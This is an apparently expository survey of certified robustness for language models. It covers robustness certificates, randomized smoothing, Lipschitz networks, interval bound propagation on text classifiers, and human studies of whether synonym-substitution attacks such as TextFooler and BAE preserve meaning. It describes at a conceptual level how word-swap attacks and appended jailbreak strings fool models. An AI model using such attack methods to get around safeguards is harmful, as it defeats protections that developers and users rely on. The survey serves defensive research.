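# Certified robustness for language models: why it has been hard to achieve, and whether it is worth pursuing

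## What a robustness certificate proves

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning in which researchers prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a model's output. It grew out of the discovery, around 2013, that an attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Text models have the same weakness. Swapping a few words for synonyms can flip a program's rating of a review from favourable to unfavourable, and adding a string of gibberish to the end of a request can get a chatbot to produce output that its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers can now prove that many individual images have no adversarial examples near them, even for large networks. Such proofs have been much harder to achieve for text, and few developers of working systems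 use them for either images or text.

### The definition

Let F be a classifier, x an input and r a distance. F is locally robust at x, to radius r, if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance r of x.

A robustness certificate is a proof of that statement for one particular x. The altered inputs x′ it covers are its perturbation set, and the largest r for which the proof succeeds is the certified radius.

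What a certificate proves depends on how distance is measured. For images, researchers mostly use two measures. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 lets an attacker shift every pixel by up to two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), an ℓ2 radius of 1 allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel, 25 steps to each of 100 pixels, or 8 steps to each of 1,000. The distance measure and the radius are part of the threat model, which states what an attacker can change and what counts as success. A certificate for small pixel changes gives no guarantee against an attacker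 who rotates the image.

An empirical defence is supported only by the attacks it has withstood, not by a proof. The best known is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. They then attack the trained network and measure the share of test images it still classifies correctly. That share is an upper bound on the true robustness, because a better attack may succeed where the chosen ones failed, and better attacks have broken many published defences. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders. A certificate ends this game for the inputs it covers, because the proof does not depend on any particular attack.

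A network can resist attacks on far more inputs than anyone can prove it robust on. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) tested an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, allowing changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. Strong attacks failed on 72% of the test images, but the verification program could not certify any of the first ten, even with 1,000 seconds per image. The network may well be robust on most of those images despite the lack of proof.

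### Soundness, completeness and certified accuracy

A certifier is a program that takes F, x and r and tries to prove that F is locally robust at x within distance r. It is sound if it certifies only inputs at which F is locally robust. A sound certifier is also complete if it always finds either a proof or a counterexample, which is an x′ within distance r of x that F puts in a different class. An incomplete certifier sometimes stops without determining whether an adversarial example exists.

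Complete verification is an NP-complete problem for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. In the worst case, the running time of every known method grows extremely fast with the size of the network, so work on large networks relies on certifiers that are sound but incomplete. A certifier that is proved sound on paper can still be unsound in code, because the proofs assume exact real numbers and computers round. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in the reference code of one certifier. The code certified a model on 98.42% of a test set at radius 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

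Certified accuracy, which some papers call verified accuracy, is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the certifier proves robust at a given radius. It is a lower bound on the model's accuracy against any attacker who stays within that radius, provided that the true class does not change there. Testing the model with actual attacks gives an upper bound. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, the network with the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 scores 64.4%, and attacks fail on 67.7% of the test images, so its true accuracy against such attackers lies between those two figures.

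That measure accounts for correctness only because test images come with labels. A certificate by itself shows only that an output is stable. A program that answered "cat" to every picture would earn a certificate of any radius for each one. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) go further in *Position*. They argue that because an input that has already been tampered with can also receive a certificate, the certificate carries no information about whether an attack took place. Mangal and colleagues draw a more reassuring conclusion from the same mathematics. Suppose an attacker has moved an input by at most r, and the certifier then proves robustness to radius r at the altered input. The original must lie inside that certified region, so the model gives both inputs the same class and the attack has failed. Both arguments are valid, but they differ on whether a real attacker will stay within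 r.

### Three ways to find a proof for images

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit can take over the whole perturbation set. Mao and colleagues illustrate it with the toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where each input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The sum then lies between −2 and 2, the ReLU narrows this to between 0 and 2, and so y lies between 0 and 2. In a classifier, the verifier bounds the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of its closest rival. If the lowest possible margin is above zero, no input in the set changes the class. The computed ranges include every possible value, but they are too wide because plain interval arithmetic ignores the links between quantities. For example, it gives x₁ − x₁ a range from −2 to 2, though the answer is always 0. The excess compounds with depth. Verifiers can tighten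 the ranges with more computation, and developers can train a network so that even crude ranges suffice. Surprisingly, training with the crudest bounds still gives the best results, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). The paper also reports that much of the progress claimed in recent years shrinks once every method is tuned equally carefully.

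The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. If the constant L of a network's scores is known, a certificate can be computed with one run of the network. For ℓ2 changes, the certified radius is margin / (√2 × L), so a margin of 1 and a constant of 1 give a radius of 0.71. Finding a small, valid L is difficult. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives an upper bound, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, which shrinks the radius to almost nothing. Researchers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is at most 1, often by using weight matrices that rotate a list of numbers without stretching it, and then train for large margins. Brau and colleagues compare two networks around a single CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 that vanishes within a distance of about 0.07, while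 a Lipschitz-bounded one is guaranteed to keep its answer out to 0.24. The method does not carry over directly to language models because standard attention, which combines information from different words, has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a closed box. Take any base classifier f, make many copies of x, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and return the class that f assigns most often. This procedure is itself a classifier, g, and the certificate belongs to g rather than to f. Write pA for the probability that f puts a noisy copy in the leading class, and pB for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the output of g cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

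R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, with a share p of the area to its left. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two points are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

Moving x by a small amount δ shifts the distribution of noisy copies, but the old and new distributions overlap so much that the vote cannot change far. To bound the change, Cohen and colleagues considered every base classifier consistent with the vote at x and found the one for which the leading class would lose the most votes after the move. That classifier splits the input space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. With two classes, it still gives the leading class a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the move. This share stays above one half until ‖δ‖ reaches σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is again 0.64 in the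 example above. Because this worst-case classifier is consistent with the vote at x, no larger radius can be proved from the vote shares alone.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling. In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the leading class and another 100,000 to put a lower limit on pA. If 90,000 of the 100,000 fall in the leading class, that limit is about 0.897 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.63. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, with at most a 0.1% chance that the procedure returns a radius that is too large. The procedure also requires many runs of the network for every input.

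### How far image certification has come

In the 2025 talk *Certified Trustworthiness in the era of Large Language Models*, Linyi Li put certified accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, above 93% for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, and called that problem almost solved. The figure was above 60% for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and above 35% for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, at an ℓ2 radius of 2. The ImageNet figure is a real improvement on 2019, when smoothing reached 19% at the same radius.

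Newer results have come from Lipschitz networks. These networks and smoothing are the leading methods for ℓ2 changes, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled a Lipschitz network to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*.

| Images | Permitted change | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Source |
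|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ 0.3 | 94.0% | 98.6% | Mao and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 64.4% | 78.8% | Mao and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 35.4% | 54.3% | Mao and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 36/255 | 81.7% | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 36/255 | 41.2% | 57.0% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 1 | 37% | 57% | Cohen and colleagues |

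At radius 1 on ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter network of 2026 still trails the smoothed classifier of 2019, but its guarantee has no sampling error and requires only a single run. The column for unaltered images shows that training for certification lowers ordinary accuracy. The architecture that Mao and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 reaches 91.3% with standard training, but 78.8% or 54.3%, depending on the radius, when they train it for certification. Li judges bound propagation and related relaxations best suited to models with fewer than a million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a typical language model.

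### From pixels to tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it uses in all further computation. The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. If each word is one token, the Hamming distance between "the film was good" and "the film was great" is 1. The edit distance, also known as the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Inserting "not" to get "the film was not good" gives an edit distance of 1 from the original, but the Hamming distance is undefined because the texts differ in length. The two measures can also disagree for texts of equal length. The Hamming distance between "the film was good" and "film was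 good fun" is 4 because all four positions differ, but the edit distance is 2 because deleting "the" and inserting "fun" turns the first into the second.

The proofs for images assume a continuous input, in which a pixel can change by a tiny amount and the result is still a picture. But the smallest possible change to a text is one whole token. One can add Gaussian noise to the embedding of "good", but almost no point near it is the embedding of a word. A single edit can also change the meaning a lot, such as changing "is great" to "not great". The set of altered texts is finite but soon becomes too large to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of 20 tokens has about a million variants at Hamming distance 1 and about 475 billion at distance 2.

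Image certificates also rely on inputs having a fixed size. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances compare two pictures pixel by pixel, which works because a classifier resizes every picture to the same grid. Inserting one token near the start of a text shifts every later token by one position, so a position-by-position comparison shows a change almost everywhere. Brau and colleagues note that Lipschitz certification needs a dedicated distance to apply to text.

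The last assumption is that the model returns one label from a list, as an image classifier does. Every method above depends on comparing the leading label with its rivals. A program that sorts reviews or filters spam also returns a label, but a chatbot returns text of any length. For a chatbot, F(x′) = F(x) would require the same reply, word for word, to a question and to a lightly edited copy of it. Voting fails as well, since a thousand noisy prompts may produce a thousand differently worded replies. Before anyone can prove that a chatbot's output stays the same, someone has to specify which feature of the output matters. Li has proposed the attitude of the response, which must not change when an attacker adds, removes or modifies up to a set percentage of the tokens in a detailed prompt. In 2025 Li was still testing whether robustness in that sense goes along with trustworthiness in other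 respects.

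## Deciding which altered texts should count as equivalent

To certify a text model's robustness, researchers must first specify exactly which altered inputs should leave its output unchanged. This is fairly easy for images. If no pixel changes by more than 2/255, a person can hardly see the difference, so the correct label stays the same. Every edit to a text is visible, but only some edits change the correct output, so researchers have to decide which ones do.

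Let M(x) be the set of texts that should get the same output as x, and S(x) the perturbation set that a certificate covers. Ideally the two would match. If S(x) contains texts outside M(x), the certificate requires the model to give the same output for texts that should get different ones. If S(x) leaves out part of M(x), the certificate doesn't protect against an attacker who uses the missing rewordings.

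No distance on strings produces M(x). Inserting "not" into "the film was good" reverses its meaning with one word edit. "I enjoyed every minute of it" roughly keeps the meaning but is six word edits away, because the two sentences share no words. Any radius that includes the paraphrase therefore includes the negation. It also includes every other text of six words or fewer, such as "the shop closes at noon", because six edits can turn a four-word sentence into any of them. Counting edits differently would change the numbers, but a measure that depends only on the characters or words cannot account for their meaning.

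Equivalence depends on the task, so sameness of meaning is not quite the right target either. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern English from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but can change its correct label. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, had a related difficulty with negation when they generated variants of sentences for two classifiers. One classifier recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, so "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" is an acceptable variant of the question without "not". The other recognises medical questions, and for it they left negation out because changing "pain when straightening knee" to "no pain when straightening knee" makes the label ambiguous.

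### Substitutes for meaning

In practice, researchers replace M(x) with something a program can compute. The sentence "I highly recommend this film" shows where the usual substitutes fail.

One substitute is a list of permitted replacements for each word. Some lists come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. Others come from word embeddings, which place words used in similar contexts close together. Opposites also occur in similar contexts, so researchers adjust the embeddings to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart, and take the 30 or 50 nearest neighbours of each word.

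Such lists give the same substitutes for a word whatever sentence it appears in. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, note that WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", which would turn the example into "I highly urge this film". They examined 26,600 swaps made by PWWS, an attack program that draws on WordNet, and found that only 20% used a synonym in the right sense, while 75% used a synonym of some other sense. Synonyms were rarer among embedding neighbours. Of 30 candidates for a word, on average 0.2 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.0 were synonyms in another sense, 1.6 were other forms of the same word and 27 were none of these. Chiang and Lee used WordNet to define synonyms and did not ask people to judge the 27, so some of them may be acceptable. The lists also leave out "this film is well worth seeing", because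 no word-for-word swap produces it.

Counting edits requires no dictionary, and it suits misspellings. "Recomend" is one character away from "recommend", and any reader can correct it. But if edits are counted in words, "I highly recommend this film" is one substitution away from "I hardly recommend this film", which is a bad review, and six edits away from "this film is well worth seeing", which is a good one.

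Verifiers designed for images need a continuous set of inputs, which embeddings can provide. The certifier covers every point within some radius of a word's or sentence's embedding. A larger radius includes more real sentences, but they don't reliably keep the original meaning. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news texts and measured how far the embeddings moved in the Universal Sentence Encoder, a widely used sentence-embedding program. Replacing words with their opposites moved the embedding about as far as replacing them with synonyms. A radius large enough to include "I highly commend this film" could therefore also include a version that advises against seeing it.

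### What readers make of the altered texts

A word-substitution attack swaps words in a text for permitted replacements until a classifier changes its answer. A certificate over the same replacements would have to cover every text the attack can produce, so we can test the set of replacements by asking readers whether those texts are equivalent to the originals.

Morris and colleagues tested two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which both replace words with others that have nearby embeddings. For each attack and each collection of reviews, they picked 100 altered texts that had fooled a classifier. Ten paid online workers saw each text beside its original, with the changes highlighted, and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average ratings were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, below the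 minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues proposed. In one film review, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and the classifier switched from negative to positive, which was not obviously a mistake.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested whether individual word swaps preserved meaning. The swaps came from four attacks on BERT, a language model that many text classifiers build on. For each attack, five workers rated 100 swaps from 1 to 7 on how well they preserved the meaning, seeing each swap in a window of 11 words. TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its swaps scored above 5, the value for "somewhat agree".

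Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues also estimated what share of whole texts keep their meaning. If each swap is acceptable with probability q, and the swaps are independent, a text with i swaps is acceptable with probability qⁱ. With q = 0.24, that gives 24% for one swap and 1.4% for three. Averaged over the number of words each attack changed, the estimate was about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, the weakest of the four. The paper's headline claim that between 96% and 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning is based on these estimates. But nobody rated the whole texts, and the calculation counts a text as unacceptable if even one swap is. Swaps in the same sentence are also not independent, although Hauser and colleagues argue that assuming independence overstates the share of attacks that preserve meaning.

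In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) did ask about whole texts. They showed 378 people more than 3,000 original and altered reviews of up to 50 words. The alterations came from nine attacks, including the four that Hauser and colleagues had tested. Readers gave the correct label, positive or negative, to 88.8% of the originals but 71.9% of the altered texts. They suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals. The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether readers chose the correct label, which is further evidence against judging equivalence by counting edits.

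| Attack | Source of replacement words | Meaning kept by single swaps, 1–7 (Hauser and colleagues) | Meaning kept by whole texts, 1–4 (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Correct label from readers (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | nearby embeddings | 3.47 | 2.47 | 85.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 2.70 | 2.09 | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | words that BERT predicts | 2.55 | 2.07 | 71.1% |
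| BAE | words that BERT predicts | 1.85 | 1.7 | 55.4% |

The attacks rank in the same order on every measure, although the two groups used different texts, judges and questions. The scores themselves differ because the groups asked different questions. Readers labelled TextFooler's reviews almost as accurately as the originals, but gave them a low score for preserving meaning. A clumsy synonym can distort a sentence's meaning and still leave it recognisable as a bad review. Only the label matters for a certificate on a review classifier, so Hauser and colleagues' estimate overstates the problem for these classifiers. The problem is real with BAE, however, because readers labelled its texts little better than chance.

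Developers of attacks have reported better results for their own methods. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), workers classified altered film reviews only 2% less accurately than the originals. *SemAttack* (2022) reports the same gap for a sample of 50 altered English reviews. But *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which compared several attacks, found that all of them lost some of the original sentiment in order to fool more classifiers. A small check in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) suggests the same tradeoff. On sentences about finance, the original label remained correct for 59% of the texts from the paper's own attack and 50% of those from the strongest rival. It remained correct for every text from an ordinary paraphrasing program, but that program fooled the classifier only about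 an eighth as often as the paper's attack.

Attacks select unusual members of a perturbation set, and typical members are more likely to preserve meaning. *Double Perturbation* (2021) found that a synonym swap preserved sentiment in 85% of the original sentences shown to annotators, but in only 71% of the nearby sentences that a search had selected as vulnerable to the swap. The better quality of typical members does little to help certification, because a certificate has to hold for every member of the set.

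Researchers can define the sets more strictly. Morris and colleagues asked more workers how similar two words or passages had to be to keep the same meaning, and raised TextFooler's thresholds to match. Average ratings rose to about 4. The attack's success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on all five datasets, including a drop from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews. Hauser and colleagues, who also tried stricter thresholds, conclude that BERT is much more robust than research on attacks suggests.

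Still, the stricter attack succeeded on between 5% and 15% of texts, depending on the dataset. In one case, it changed "film" to "films" in "skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which turned the classifier's answer from negative to positive. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), human participants also produced many meaning-preserving substitutions that fooled models.

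### The embedding gap

Casadio and colleagues study certification in embedding space. In their systems, an encoder E maps a whole sentence s to a point E(s), and a small classifier N assigns a class to that point. The verifier tries to prove that N gives every point in a region around E(s) the same class. Such a proof covers points rather than the sentences users care about. E can compute the point for any given sentence, but most points correspond to no sentence, and nobody can list all the sentences whose points fall inside a region. This mismatch between verified regions and the sentences they are meant to represent is the embedding gap.

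The simplest region is a cube or ball of fixed size. A small one is comparatively easy to verify, because N varies little across it, but it may contain no real sentence except s. Embedding spaces have many dimensions, so a cube's volume falls very quickly as its width shrinks. In 100 dimensions, halving the width divides the volume by about 10³⁰. A certificate for a small cube is valid but of little use, since it may prove only that N classifies "Are you a robot?" the same way as nearby points that correspond to nothing a user could type. Enlarging the region can bring in real rewordings, such as "Am I speaking with a person?", but eventually it also brings in points that N puts in another class. The proof must then fail, even if none of those points corresponds to a sentence.

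Casadio and colleagues measure the two sides of this problem separately. Verifiability is the share of regions for which the proof succeeds. Generalisability is the extent to which verified regions contain the embeddings of other real sentences, which they test with automatically generated rewordings. When the regions are balls of fixed size, smaller balls are more verifiable but less generalisable. They say that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported this trade-off for text before. Earlier papers reported verification rates without checking generalisability, so some of the high rates may come from regions that contain almost no sentences.

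Their alternative is to build each region from actual rewordings. They generate variants of a sentence by altering characters ("Are you a robt?"), altering words, and having language models rephrase it. They then embed the variants and enclose the resulting points in a box. The tightest convex shape around the points would fit better, but computing it precisely is infeasible in so many dimensions. A box with sides parallel to the axes includes a lot of unwanted space, so they also rotate the box to fit the points more closely.

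Casadio and colleagues tried this on 6,800 queries built around the question "Are you a robot?" and on 2,917 medical and non-medical queries. Boxes built from rewordings were more verifiable and more generalisable than regions of fixed size. They compared the regions' volumes and attributed part of the gain to better size and part to better shape. They also searched inside the boxes for the points that N handled worst and trained N on them, which raised verifiability further without reducing generalisability.

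The boxes narrow the gap but don't close it, because some rewordings change the meaning. Vicuna, a language model, rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks what the chatbot is. A certified region that contains both sentences guarantees the wrong class for one of them, so the certificate's value depends partly on the program that writes the rewordings. Casadio and colleagues assess the rewordings with human ratings and automatic similarity scores, and propose reporting such embedding errors alongside the verification rate. The proofs also cover only N, which has about 10,000 parameters, and take the much larger encoder as given.

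### Whether similarity can have a formal definition

Mangal and colleagues argue that no formal definition of similarity in meaning can support a certificate. They discuss images, but the argument applies at least as well to text. Since no formula captures similarity of meaning, the obvious alternative is to train a second model as a judge and let the perturbation set be everything the judge accepts. Mangal and colleagues conclude that any certificate that relies on the judge is unsound, because the judge is an opaque network that may have adversarial examples of its own, and an attacker can look for an input that fools both models.

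Taken literally, that conclusion is too strong, because a trained judge J is a program, and "all x′ for which J(x, x′) is at least t" is an exact definition. A proof that F gives the same output for every text in that set would be sound, but we cannot prove that the set matches M(x). If J wrongly rejects a harmless rewording, that rewording lies outside S(x) and F may misclassify it. The certificate would still be true, but it would not cover this case. A synonym list can fail in the same way, but it is easier to check, because a person can read 30 candidate words and remove the bad ones but cannot read every sentence that a network would accept.

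Experiments show that an altered text can get a high similarity score without keeping the original's meaning. BAE accepts a text only if an encoder scores its similarity to the original at 0.936 or more, the strictest limit among the four attacks in the table, but its texts preserve meaning worst. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with random common ones, the score still stayed roughly above 0.80, while attacks often set their limit at about 0.85 or lower. TextFooler compares the text after each swap with the previous version instead of the original, so small permitted changes can add up to a large one. When Hauser and colleagues changed the attack to always compare with the original, its success rate on news texts fell from 85% to 25%. They also found that people were much more likely to accept a swap with a high similarity score. The scores are therefore informative on average, but an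 attack searches for the cases in which they are wrong.

Current language models are presumably better judges than those older encoders, but two recent papers give grounds for caution. In *YESciEval* (2025), a judge with eight billion parameters gave overly high marks to scientific answers that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, though it was judging quality and not similarity. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) describes a baseball report into which a model had inserted phrases such as "stock market" to change its topic to business. A person who recognises the famous pitcher in the report may discount the insertions, while a judging model may give weight to both the pitcher and the insertions. Human judgement also has no sharp boundary for a model to reproduce. In Morris and colleagues' survey, only about five of the ten workers, on average, chose the most popular of the five possible answers.

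Mangal and colleagues' case for certification does not require M(x). They defend robustness to small pixel changes as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, and the same reasoning works for text. If every member of S(x) belongs to M(x), a model that is robust over M(x) must also be robust over S(x). Any failure on S(x) therefore shows that the model is not robust over M(x), however many rewordings S(x) leaves out. For example, a classifier whose answer changes when "film" becomes "films" is not robust to paraphrase in general. Success on S(x) proves much less, because an attacker can still use any rewording outside the set. Jailbreaks have no natural limit on their form, so S(x) leaves out an enormous number of them.

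This defence works only if S(x) excludes doubtful texts. If it allows "hardly" to replace "highly", a certificate proves that the classifier gives a good review and a bad one the same label, and training for such certificates would train it to ignore the difference. A replacement list that is safe for one task may be unsafe for another. Casadio and colleagues note that changing "good" to "best" can alter whether one sentence follows from another, even though both words are favourable in a review. Judging by the human studies, the replacement lists behind BAE and PWWS are too permissive to serve as a minimal requirement. Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler is much closer to suitable, since readers on average agreed that its changes preserved the meaning.

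## Computing worst-case bounds through a text network

Suppose an attacker can replace each word of a ten-word sentence with any of five substitutes. Each position has six options, counting the original word, so the perturbation set contains 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, sentences. When a set is small, a certifier can get an exact answer for a network of any design or size by running the classifier on every member. But each extra word multiplies the number of runs by six. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) let an attacker replace every word of a film review. The median review had 10³¹ permitted versions, and the maximum was 10²⁷¹.

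Bound propagation computes with the whole set of sentences at once instead of checking each one. Jia and colleagues (2019) applied its simplest form, interval bound propagation, to text, as did *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019). However many sentences the set contains, interval bound propagation takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, one for the lower end of each value's range and one for the upper end.

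### Boxes around words

For each position in the text, the certifier looks up the embeddings of all permitted words and records the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains every permitted embedding. As for images, the certifier then computes ranges layer by layer and checks whether the correct class is guaranteed to keep the highest score.

A made-up classifier shows both the method and its weakness. Each word's embedding has two numbers. For the review "nice little film", the classifier adds up the numbers for all three words and calls the review favourable if the total is above 5.

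| Permitted words and their embeddings | True sum for each word | Box | Sums the box allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice (3, 1), pleasant (1, 3) | 4, 4 | 1 to 3, 1 to 3 | 2 to 6 |
| little (0, 1), small (1, 0) | 1, 1 | 0 to 1, 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| film (1, 1), movie (1, 2) | 2, 3 | 1, 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 |

All eight versions of the review have a total of 7 or 8, so the classifier is robust. But the certifier fails to prove it, because adding up the last column gives a range from 4 to 11, which extends below 5. The range is too wide because the boxes include points that are not the embedding of any word. For example, (1, 1) in the first box combines the first number of "pleasant" with the second number of "nice".

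An easy repair here is to add the two numbers of each word before taking ranges. The certifier then gets exactly 4 for the first position, exactly 1 for the second and 2 to 3 for the third, so the total runs from 7 to 8. Jia and colleagues similarly added a trained layer that processes each word separately and drew the boxes around its output, so training could arrange the words to fit their boxes tightly. When they drew the boxes around the original embeddings instead, they could not raise certified accuracy above 52.2% on development data. The repair works only until the network combines words. After that, each unit depends on several positions, and the certifier has to work with ranges.

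A box for every position also lets every word change at once. Huang and colleagues wanted to certify against a limited number of changes, so they used a tighter shape. Let x be the list of embeddings for the original sentence, and d₁ and d₂ the shifts caused by single swaps at two different positions. Making both swaps gives x + d₁ + d₂, which is halfway between x + 2d₁ and x + 2d₂. A region whose corners are x and the points reached by doubling each single-swap shift therefore contains the result of every pair of swaps. For three swaps, the certifier triples the shifts. The region has only one more corner than there are single swaps.

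This region also contains many points that correspond to no sentence, and it is larger when substitutes lie far apart. Huang and colleagues tested embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms closer together. With an ordinarily trained network and one permitted swap, this increased the number of verified sentences by up to 33.2%.

### What the 2019 classifiers could certify

Even with these repairs, interval bounds certify little on an ordinary network, so both groups trained their networks to have tight bounds. They minimized a combination of the usual error and the worst error the intervals allowed, and gradually increased the permitted changes or the weight on the worst case during training.

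Jia and colleagues allowed each word to be replaced by up to eight of its neighbours in word embeddings adjusted to separate opposites, and removed substitutes that a language model scored as implausible in context. Their certificates therefore have the same weaknesses as those based on other synonym lists. They tested two tasks. One was to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The other, from the SNLI dataset, was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither, and the attacker could alter only the second sentence.

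Huang and colleagues tested synonym swaps on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and typing errors on both SST and AG News, a collection of news texts. Each typing error replaced a character with one particular neighbour on the keyboard.

| Text and permitted changes | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after certified training | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, every word (Jia and colleagues) | 89% | 81% | 74.2% |
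| SNLI, every word of one sentence (Jia and colleagues) | 83% | 79% | 72.7% |
| SST, up to 3 words (Huang and colleagues) | 84.8% | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| SST, up to 3 characters (Huang and colleagues) | 79.8% | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| AG News, up to 2 characters (Huang and colleagues) | 89.5% | 87.6% | 87.1% |

The certified figures are close to the accuracy on unaltered texts, much closer than for most image classifiers in the earlier table. Jia and colleagues also attacked their IMDB network with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate texts. The network still classified 75.0% of reviews correctly, so its true robust accuracy lies between the certified 74.2% and 75.0%. An ordinarily trained network of the same type classified only 7.9% correctly under the attack. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking them took over three hours. Certified training took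 two to four times as long as ordinary training.

The IMDB result is the most impressive in the table because the reviews have too many possible versions to check one by one, which is when interval bounds matter. Each SST sentence had at most 5,136 versions with up to three synonym swaps, or about 1.4 million with up to three typing errors. Huang and colleagues got the certified figures in their rows by running their networks on every version. For the synonym swaps, the same check would be practical on a much larger network, since it needs only a few thousand runs per sentence.

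Exhaustive checking also showed that testing with attacks can greatly overstate robustness. An adversarially trained network for SST withstood an attack with typing errors on 74.9% of sentences. When Huang and colleagues tried every permitted set of errors, the network withstood them all on only 25.8%. In "you've seen them a million times", for example, the attack failed to change the label, but changing "seen" to "sern" switched the label from negative to positive.

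A simpler defence would be to give all synonyms the same embedding, so that swapping them could not affect the network. Jia and colleagues tried this. If "good" is a neighbour of "decent", and "decent" is a neighbour of "adequate", all three must share an embedding, along with their other neighbours, and so on. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

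All these networks were small and shallow. The strongest IMDB network was convolutional. It combined neighbouring words with fixed weights, then averaged the results over the review. Huang and colleagues used a similar design and expected more layers to loosen the bounds.

### Networks that read one word at a time

Jia and colleagues also certified an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and updates a list of numbers, called its state, after each one. Its certified accuracy on IMDB was 63.0%, 11 percentage points below the convolutional network's. A review of several hundred words requires several hundred updates, and each update can further widen the ranges computed for the state.

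Later certifiers focused on these recurrent networks. *Cert-RNN*, from 2021, illustrates the calculation with the phrase "amazing movie", in which "great" or "outstanding" can replace "amazing", and "film" or "drama" can replace "movie". The certifier computes a region containing every state the network can reach with these substitutions, then checks whether the whole region lies on the correct side of the boundary between classes.

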